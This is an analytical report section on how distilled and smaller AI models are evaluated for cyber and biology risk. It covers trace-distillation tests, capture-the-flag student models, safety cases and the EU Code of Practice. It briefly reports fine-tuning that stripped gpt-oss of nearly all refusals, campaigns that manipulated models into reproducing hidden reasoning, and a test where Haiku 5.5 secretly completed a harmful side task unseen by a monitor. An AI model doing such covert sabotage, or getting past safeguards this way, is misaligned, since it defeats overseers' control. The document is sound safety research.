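Lorica reports that Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train. These objections do not refute the whole proposal, since Pachocki asked for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, but the proposal would have to rely heavily on those measurements.

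Loss per token is also hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. For example, if a model with a loss of 0.90 per token used 30% more tokens for the same text and predicted the whole text equally well, its loss would fall to 0.69 per token. That would put it inside Pachocki's window with no gain in ability. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if everyone also used the same text.

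For distilled models, the gap that Kaplan describes is at least as wide. Training on a teacher's reasoning traces normally comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect the underlying model's pretraining loss. A rule based on that loss would have given almost the same result for DeepSeek's 32B student as for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same family and size, which solved only about a quarter as many AIME 2025 problems. Measuring the student's loss after distillation wouldn't help much, because fine-tuning on traces can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text while making it better at mathematics.

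## Tests of distilled and small models in cybersecurity and biology

A tester who doesn't trust forecasts from general scores can test a student model directly on the risky skill. Most published tests of this kind are in cybersecurity, where a program can check whether an attack worked and an isolated computer can contain it. Biology has many written tests but few in a real laboratory.

### Full traces against summaries

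OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, reports a test of how well OpenAI protects its models against distillation by hiding their raw reasoning and showing users a summary. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the design and the scores. A teacher from OpenAI's Astra class of models worked through programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model, and one trained on the teacher's full reasoning traces while the other trained on the summaries. OpenAI then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning.

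It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another security test. The scores below are percentages, measured with the largest reasoning budget (about 520,000 tokens, by a weighted count).

| Stage | ExploitBench, summaries | ExploitBench, full traces | SEC-bench Pro, summaries | SEC-bench Pro, full traces |
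|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces did better in every comparison, including at exploiting flaws, even though its training material was programming and defence. OpenAI concludes that full traces of permitted work can teach skills that apply well beyond that work, and that protecting the traces limits what a copier gains.

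The second test supports this less strongly than the first. Reinforcement learning left the gap on ExploitBench at about 0.46 log-odds but shrank the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 2.3 to 0.3. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that after such training, approximate traces improved reasoning as much as full hidden ones. OpenAI plans to repeat its experiment with other student models and training methods, and the results should show which of its two tests is more typical.

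The 1.5% score is the most important number for testers because light training raised that student's score to 30.6%, an improvement of 3.4 log-odds. An upper bound based on its score just after distillation would have failed almost immediately.

A small reasoning budget could also have misled a tester. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the other student (18.0% versus 13.6%) when they were limited to about 16,000 tokens. With a larger budget, the other student was more capable.

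OpenAI has since made full traces harder to obtain. In its internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Users can still see summaries. Measuring how much these help someone copy a model requires comparing a student distilled with their help to the same student trained only by reinforcement learning. A comparison between two distilled students lacks that baseline.

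### Students trained on security exercises

Two papers from 2025 give more detail about weaker models. Both use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player finds a hidden piece of text, the flag, by breaking a deliberately flawed program or cipher. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, trained students of 7 to 32 billion parameters without running any of the training exercises. They proceeded as follows:

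1. They collected 6,188 public write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved an exercise.
2. One copy of DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general-purpose model, played the competitor and saw only the exercise.
3. A second copy played the computer and invented a plausible reply to each command. It could see the write-up and the flag, and gave a short hint when the first copy got stuck.
4. They kept the logs that ended with the right flag and passed other quality checks, and trained the students on the 9,464 that were short enough.

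The teacher struggled to find flags without hints, so the students learned partly from the human competitors, through the teacher. The teacher's unaided ability therefore did not limit what the training data could contain.

The table gives the percentage of exercises each student solved in one attempt, before and after training. The SWE-agent-LM models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that other researchers had specialised for software engineering.

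| Student | High school (91 exercises) | University (192) | Professional (40) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41.8 → 64.8 | 1.6 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 23.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 60.4 → 73.6 | 2.6 → 9.9 | 12.5 → 20.0 | 20.1 → 29.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 → 82.4 | 4.7 → 13.5 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1 → 47.3 | 2.0 → 4.2 | 0.0 → 7.5 | 10.8 → 16.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 0.0 → 46.2 | 0.0 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 7.5 | 0.0 → 16.7 |
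| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.1 → 71.4 | 4.7 → 9.9 | 10.0 → 15.0 | 23.2 → 27.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM 32B | 34.1 → 71.4 | 4.2 → 6.8 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 12.7 → 26.3 |

Zhuo and colleagues report that the best student did about as well as its teacher. It came within four percentage points of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 37.2%.

There is no sign of an extra loss on the hard exercises. For the 32B Qwen3 student, training added 0.9 log-odds on the high-school set, 1.2 on the university set and 1.4 on the professional set, although the last figure rests on only five more exercises solved.

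However, the labels are a poor guide to how hard the exercises are for models. After training, every student scored higher on the professional exercises than on the university ones. A tester who used the university score as an upper bound for the professional exercises would have set the limit too low each time. Every student was tested on the same 40 professional exercises, so this could be a quirk of the selection.

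#### Whether coding skill predicted security skill

Models trained to repair software were at first bad at breaking it. The 32B specialist solved barely half as many exercises as the general model of the same size, and the 7B specialist solved none. When the researchers read the 7B model's attempts, they found that it was failing to follow basic instructions, apparently because it had adapted too closely to software-repair tasks.

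Before security training, the 7B specialist solved none of 323 exercises, which would ordinarily put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on its success rate. After two passes through the training logs, it solved 54, or 16.7%, almost the same as the 16.8% that the general 7B model reached with the same training. The specialist's zero came from its habitual behavior, so the limit would have held only until somebody changed that behavior.

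The paper doesn't correlate coding scores with security scores, so its evidence on how they relate comes from two specialist models in one family. Within each family, size was a more reliable guide, because the larger students always solved more exercises overall after training.

#### How little data was enough

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real computers instead of an imagined one. They built 658 working exercises, had DeepSeek-V3-0324 and a second teacher, Qwen3-Coder, attempt them, and trained students on 486 successful logs. The 32B Qwen3 student solved 31.9% of the same 323 test exercises. It solved five fewer exercises than the best *Cyber-Zero* student, which was trained on about twenty times as many logs.

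The number of copied outputs is therefore a weak measure of what a student could learn from them. A student may learn as much from verified solutions to varied problems as from many times as many unverified ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second teacher also helped, and Zhuo and colleagues found that using more than one teacher improved the results.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

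The students above show what a particular training recipe achieved. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models OpenAI released for anyone to download. They assumed the attacker had expertise in reinforcement learning and millions of dollars of computing power, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

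They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version for biology and another for cyberattacks.

The cyber version trained on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, using a terminal and a web browser. Its score on professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers also built five simulated networks in which an attacker must chain several steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

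In line with the theory of upper bounds, Wallace and colleagues interpret a poor score as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out serious attacks alone, but they don't take a good score as proof that it can carry them out. A poor score is weaker evidence about what a model could do with a person's help, because many failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach, and a person could correct some of these.

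The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. They consider that feasible for a well-funded attacker who searches public code offline, but think it would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The study also tested distillation by training gpt-oss on successful solutions written by a precursor of o3. In a variant, gpt-oss first put the solutions into its own words. Neither version improved its score. This seems to conflict with *Cyber-Zero*, where training on logs added about 10 points to each Qwen3 student. The difference is probably because gpt-oss already had extensive training as an agent, so it had less to learn. The solutions also came from high-school and uncategorised exercises, and gpt-oss already did well on the high-school ones. The result therefore doesn't rule out a gain from training on a much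 stronger teacher's solutions to harder problems.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The result may not hold as an upper bound, since somebody could find a better method. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that restoring the hazardous documents removed from the original training data might have made the model more capable.

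### Biology on paper

The worst-case training had more resources to draw on in biology. The researchers let the model practise with a web browser and specialist question sets, including WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They then gave it four tests.

| Test | What it asks for | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Above the expert baseline of 20%, below o3 |
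| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about practical know-how | One point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | The mistake in a laboratory protocol | Slightly above DeepSeek's R1-0528, below o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | The reason an experiment went wrong | Above the other open models, below o3 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. After fine-tuning, it outscored the experts. Its result on debugging protocols is better evidence of a real weakness, because the model remained below the expert baseline even after training on protocols with deliberately inserted errors.

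Part of that weakness could come from not knowing rarely stated facts. The questions in TroubleshootingBench cover 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that can't be found online. A small model has less room to store facts, as the flat recall scores of the Qwen3.5 models suggested, and a web search can't supply unpublished ones.

Other results from the study only partly support this. Majority voting raised the AIME scores of DeepSeek's distilled models but not the biology scores of gpt-oss, as one would expect if gpt-oss lacked facts. But OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general scores and no such reduction. Halving the text may leave most facts in place, so this isn't a strong test of what happens when facts are missing.

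None of these scores come from a student with only a few billion parameters. Such a model would probably do worse on unpublished know-how.

### Written scores and laboratory help

These tests are proxies for what people could do with a model's help, and they can overstate a risk as well as understate it. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

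Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The researchers chose models that did well on biology benchmarks. Leading models had outscored experts on some of these benchmarks. The versions in the trial ran without the usual safety filters.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). In the simplest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of model users succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Model users also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

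Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The researchers combined all the tasks after the fact and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from slight harm to substantial help, but they make a very large effect unlikely.

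The participants' records suggest why high benchmark scores didn't lead to success in the laboratory. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching.

Tasks on a computer gave a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was a test of long written answers on virology, where novices scored slightly lower with models (0.53) than without them (0.58). A novice can hand in an answer or a program that a model writes, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the model's instructions.

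A student that matches its teacher on written biology tests may therefore add less practical danger than its scores suggest. The trial also gives a rough upper bound for weaker students, because a model that knows less than the leading models of mid-2025 should help similar novices no more than those models did. This bound doesn't cover experts, who might need only one missing fact, and it will no longer apply once students overtake those models. That may not take long, since Qwen3.5's 9B model outscored R1 on GPQA little more than a year after R1's release.

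### Students of a teacher that has unlearned

Distillation can also fail to pass on a dangerous ability. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, but it usually hides the knowledge instead of erasing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) note in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a few steps of fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. Even when they trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material, its answers changed but it could still recover the ability quickly.

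They then trained a student from random starting weights to imitate a model that had unlearned an ability. The student acquired the behaviour they wanted but not the suppressed ability. This is probably because the ability remained in the teacher's weights but no longer affected its outputs, and the student learned only from those outputs.

Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so the researchers developed a partial version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights, then trains the noisy copy to match the unlearned model's outputs. More noise should destroy more of the hidden ability, but it also leaves more for distillation to rebuild. UNDO also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP.

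So a student could keep most of its teacher's mathematical ability but little of its hazardous knowledge, in which case a mathematics score would greatly overstate the danger. But a student that started as a pretrained model, as DeepSeek's did, may already have hazardous knowledge, and training it on the outputs of a teacher that avoids the subject does not remove that knowledge. The teacher's probabilities can also pass on information that its developer meant to withhold, as with the network that learned to recognise threes without any in its training examples. And anyone who has the hazardous texts can try to restore the missing knowledge by training the student on them.

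### Accusations of unauthorised distillation

AI companies argue that unauthorised distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the usual safeguards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

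Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records or any response from the accused companies. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, described the accusation as part of a long dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

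In September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign, begun in early July, that manipulated its models into reproducing their protected reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests on two days in July, a figure that the newspaper notes counts attempts rather than successes. OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot, which the newspaper describes as OpenAI's own judgement.

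This evidence concerns whether copying took place, not what the copiers' models learned. The June 2026 report *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, tries to fill that gap by estimating how much data was copied. It cites a figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the exchanges with Claude and says that even one company's share would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens thought to have been used in fine-tuning R1. That is plausible for MiniMax, but if the tokens were spread evenly across exchanges, DeepSeek's share would be only about 1.4 to 3.7 billion, less than the R1 figure. The success of training on 486 logs in CTF-Dojo is another reason not to judge a student model's gains by the volume of its training data.

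The think tank also argues that these companies would be unlikely to go to such trouble without some benefit. Their effort is good evidence that they expected better products, but weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, because the campaigns Anthropic describes mainly sought coding, tool use and general reasoning. OpenAI's experiment with traces partly connects ordinary skills to dangerous ones, since full traces of ordinary programming and defensive work led to higher exploitation scores than summaries did. However, the experiment tested only cybersecurity and none of the accused companies' models.

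There is less data on whether distilled models inherit their teachers' safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says, without giving measurements, that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of their teachers' safety training. This is plausible, because traces of harmless programming contain few refusals to imitate. But a student's developer can add its own safety training. Inherited safeguards may also matter little in a model that anyone can download, since Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals with a short round of training.

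The Center for a New American Security says that measuring the gain from copied data directly would require training the same model twice, with and without that data. Outsiders have neither the data nor the original models, and each full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer could run a smaller version without the accused companies' help. It would train one student model on a stronger model's outputs and an otherwise identical one on other text, then compare how well both do on dangerous tasks and how often they refuse.

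## How developers and regulators infer the risk of a smaller model

Developers rarely run laboratory trials or long attack simulations on their small models. They usually infer the risk from the model's results on easier tasks or from what they know about a larger model. Regulators have begun to write similar inferences into their rules.

### From easier tasks to harder ones

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long written them. The simplest version for AI is the inability argument, which holds that a model could not cause serious harm even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has not crossed them. It warns that such a case might not be enough even for near-term systems.

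Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out the argument in full for cyberattacks. It runs from the conclusion down to the test results:

1. **Objective.** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk models.** Each one names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest ones, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.
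3. **Proxy tasks.** If the model fails certain safer tasks, the risk model is of no concern.
4. **Evaluation.** The model scores below a set threshold on those tasks.
5. **Elicitation.** The testers drew out as much ability as the attacker in question could.

The threshold comes from human performance. In the example, the model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", so the testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks without the model. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises as proxies because a program can grade them and designers can set their difficulty.

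They describe a proxy as a task on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability, but an adequate proxy as one where failure implies that the danger is absent. The second requirement is much stricter. Under the earlier models of bounds, it holds only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the proxy measures, and a correlation across past AI models can't establish that.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models could be incomplete. A state might fine-tune the model on a private database of software flaws that the testers never had. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively to allow for better elicitation. They also note that a developer can't effectively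 withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so the safety case for an open model needs to cover risks further into the future.

#### What happens when models pass the proxies

As models improve, the fourth premise is the first to become false. It may still be true that a model that fails the easy tests is safe, but this is no longer useful once the model passes them.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), models had solved most of the company's original capture-the-flag cybersecurity exercises, so it assembled 63 harder ones that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together in July 2026, solved 96.7% of the new set. The two smaller models, Terra and Luna, also passed the threshold for "High" capability, which covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks.

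OpenAI then had to argue that Sol was below the next level, "Critical". A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI let Sol search for flaws in browsers and other widely used software over several days. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of exploits, but never built a complete, working exploit.

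This test is closer to the dangerous task than any capture-the-flag exercise, which makes the third premise easier to defend. However, long searches of real software are expensive, and a few failed searches support only a weak upper bound. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the models can do.

In biology, the proxies gave conflicting results. The table shows the best score by any of the three models on each of the four tests for the High capability level, which concerns help to novices.

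| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% |

OpenAI rated all three models High as a precaution, although the ProtocolQA result would have been enough to rule out High capability if an inability argument could rest on any one necessary skill. The rating seems right, since the threshold is the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group with PhDs, and a model that scores well below it could still help a novice.

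### From a larger model to a smaller one

When a small model passes the easy tests, its developer can still argue that it is weaker than a larger model already judged safe enough. Four recent releases used some form of this comparison.

| Smaller model | What the developer tested directly | What it inferred by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Biology, autonomy and cyber, with automated tests | No need for stricter safeguards |
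| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | High-level biology and cyber | Below Critical in cyber |
| GPT-6 Luna | High-level biology, and cyber | No need for Critical-level biology tests |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Known biological threats, with automated tests, and covert sabotage | Below the higher thresholds for novel weapons and autonomy |

#### Claude Haiku

In October 2025, Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 with weaker safeguards than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* justifies this by comparing Haiku with Sonnet 4, which already had the weaker safeguards and scored the same or higher on most of the biology tests. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It also skipped the usual government testing, on the grounds that Haiku 4.5 "is not considered a frontier model".

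Haiku scored higher than Sonnet 4 on one long virology task (0.76 to 0.60) but much lower on a second (0.17 to 0.58). Anthropic took the second result as evidence that Haiku was not reliably good at designing genetic sequences, and judged the results in aggregate. Judging in aggregate is reasonable for a general assistant, but it can hide one strong skill that a particular attacker needs. Haiku also solved 15 of 32 professional cyber exercises at least once in 30 tries, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.

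As a precaution, Anthropic tested several versions of Haiku, including some trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and reported the version that scored highest on most tests. This made a low score less likely to come from a refusal.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Haiku 5.5 as meeting its CB-1 threshold, which means that a person with only basic technical training could get substantial help from the model in making known chemical or biological weapons. About a year earlier, Anthropic had said that Haiku 4.5 remained well below a similar threshold, so the inability argument no longer holds for this line of small models.

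Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 less than its larger models. It used only automated biology tests, with no human experts or participants, because Haiku "is not at the frontier". For CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic estimated that Haiku was well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It reasoned that since those models do not meet the threshold, Haiku does not either. It therefore gave Haiku the safeguards it had used for Opus 5 rather than the broader ones on Opus 5.5, which also limit some biology research.

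In one result that did not fit the order, Haiku did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, which was one part of a test. But it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, and did poorly on long research tasks. If making a novel weapon requires all of these skills, Haiku's weaknesses support the conclusion better than its average score does.

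The inference also depends on a chain of earlier judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 bases part of its CB-2 conclusion on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which had shown several of the same disqualifying weaknesses. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares that model with Fable 5, and the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 says that Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier". If Anthropic underestimated the model at the top of such a chain, it may have underestimated the ones below it too.

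Anthropic doesn't extend this reasoning to alignment risk, the risk that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. "A less capable model can still pose this kind of risk", Anthropic writes, so it tested Haiku 5.5 directly for covert sabotage. On one test, with its reasoning hidden from the monitor, Haiku secretly completed a harmful side task 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku's rate was lower partly because it often declined to try.

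Cybersecurity also needs its own evidence. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities, so comparing it with last year's small model would no longer be informative.

#### OpenAI's smaller models

GPT-5.6 was the first family in which OpenAI rated smaller models High in any category. To test for the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI had only Sol carry out the long searches of real software. It applied the result to Terra and Luna because they are "smaller and less capable on proxy evals", including its capture-the-flag exercises.

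This inference is sound if the three models rank in the same order on capture-the-flag exercises as on real software. The exercises separate the models, and Luna scored below both Terra and the older GPT-5.5. But Sol's 96.7% is close to the ceiling, so the exercises can't measure how far ahead it is. In biology the order changed, and Terra had the family's best score on tacit knowledge. OpenAI thinks that test may be saturated, in which case the difference between Terra and Sol may be noise.

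OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Critical-level biology testing "was not required" because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High-level test. The High-level tests mainly cover laboratory troubleshooting, while the Critical-level tests cover skills such as predicting how a protein variant will behave. The inference therefore depends on the assumption that a model worse at troubleshooting is also worse at biological design.

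OpenAI's other results only partly support this assumption. GPT-6 Sol, a smaller relative of the flagship Astra, scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on virology troubleshooting (50.6% vs. 55.5%) and TroubleshootingBench (45.3% vs. 48.0%), but above it on two of the four Critical-level tests. It also narrowly beat Astra on two of the four. On one of these, which tested predicting whether a viral shell will package its contents, GPT-6 Sol had a rank correlation of 0.534, compared with 0.528 for Astra and a threshold of 0.600. These differences are tiny, and no model crossed a threshold. The results suggest that Luna's rating is probably right, but that the order of models on the easier tests is too unreliable to replace direct tests when a model is near a threshold.

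In cyber, OpenAI tested the smaller models directly:

| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| ExploitBench, with recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Sandbox Bench (escaping a restricted environment) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The order held here, and Luna's failures are good evidence of a real limit on its unaided ability. Luna scored 43.4% on the standard ExploitBench, which uses older flaws. OpenAI suspects that scores on this test are inflated because those flaws appeared in training data. A tester who used only that test would have thought Luna much more dangerous than it now appears.

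### When the larger model is not a ceiling

None of these system cards relies on distillation. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among Haiku 5.5's training data, but does not say that a larger Claude was its teacher. A tester who does know the teacher can conclude that the student is no more capable only if the student learned nothing except what that one teacher could do, and gets neither more attempts nor better tools than the teacher did.

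Reinforcement learning removes the limit set by the teacher's ability because the reward comes from the task. If a program confirms that an exploit works, the student can learn from its own successful attempts even when its teacher would have failed. In OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces, light reinforcement learning raised one student's score on SEC-bench Pro from 1.5% to 30.6%. That student probably stayed well below its Astra-class teacher, but the teacher did not limit the improvement.

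Several teachers can give a student a combination of skills that none of them has. As an invented example, suppose a task requires both biology and programming. One teacher gets the biology right 90% of the time and the programming right 20% of the time, and another has the opposite strengths. If the two parts are independent, each teacher completes the whole task 18% of the time, while a student that reaches 80% on both parts completes it 64% of the time. Zhuo and colleagues found that adding a second teacher improved their student models on security tasks. In their earlier work, the teacher also had hints drawn from human solutions, so it passed on more than it could do unaided.

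Specialised fine-tuning has a similar effect on a narrower range of tasks. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 1.5B student that tracked swapped objects more accurately than its 14B teacher. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI fine-tuned for biology to test the worst case scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge. A general index of ability would have ranked each of these models below the larger one it outperformed.

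#### More attempts for the same money

A small model can also beat a larger one on cost. *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much per token as Sonnet 5.5. If both models write answers of the same length, twenty attempts from Haiku cost the same as one from Sonnet.

Suppose the larger model solves a problem 30% of the time in a single attempt, and the smaller model costs one-twentieth as much per attempt. The smaller model can then make twenty attempts for the same money. If the attempts are independent, it needs a success rate of only 1.8% per attempt to match the larger model, since 1 − (1 − 0.018)²⁰ is about 30%. At 5% per attempt, it would succeed at least once 64% of the time. In both cases, its single-attempt score would be far below the larger model's.

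The real advantage is often smaller. According to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026), the model's price rises fivefold beyond 100,000 tokens, which would cut the twenty attempts to four if Sonnet's price did not change. Long cyberattacks could easily exceed that threshold. Small models may also need more tokens per attempt, as Qwen3.5's 9B model did, and attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes. Cheap attempts also help only if some of them can succeed, and GPT-6 Luna scored zero on recently disclosed flaws.

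The attacker also needs a way to recognise success, which is easier in hacking than in biology. A company that sells access to a model can notice thousands of similar attempts and block the account, but nobody can do this when the model runs on the attacker's own computer. The cost argument therefore applies most strongly to student models that anyone can download.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

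The European Union's rules include the comparison with a larger model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Many small distilled models are therefore not covered.

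For those that do, the Code allows lighter treatment if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model will usually have been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about how it works. The comparison then has three conditions, which the developer checks separately for each kind of risk:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
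2. On relevant, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour, available tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

Distillation from the reference model does not by itself determine whether any of these conditions is met. It matters mainly for the third, because it changes the architecture and may weaken the safeguards.

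The developer of a model that qualifies gets two main benefits. It doesn't need an independent outside evaluation, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary of the rules. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also notes that developers typically have enough information only about their own models. A company that secretly distilled a competitor's closed model could therefore hardly use that model as the reference.

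#### A distilled model under the Code

For example, suppose R1 had qualified as a safe reference model for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek wanted the same status for its 32B student. In Alibaba's tests, described earlier, the student scored lower than R1 on all five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, regional knowledge and software tool use.

If these were the relevant benchmarks, the student would meet the second condition. But none of them is a security test, so a careful assessor would also ask for capture-the-flag results. Whether the student meets the condition also depends on the number of attempts. Its majority-vote score on AIME 2024 was higher than R1's single-try score, so it would have failed if DeepSeek had compared those two figures.

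The first condition is harder to judge. Anyone can download either model, but far more people have the hardware to run and retrain the one with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek could argue that the attacks would be the same and only the number of possible attackers would rise. A regulator could reasonably respond that having more possible attackers makes the scenario materially different.

The third condition is the most serious obstacle. DeepSeek released the student without reinforcement learning and said it expected such training to raise the scores substantially, which is a reason to think the scores understate what a user could get from the student. Although the student easily passes the benchmark comparison, it should probably not get the lighter treatment until someone has tested how further training affects its security skills.

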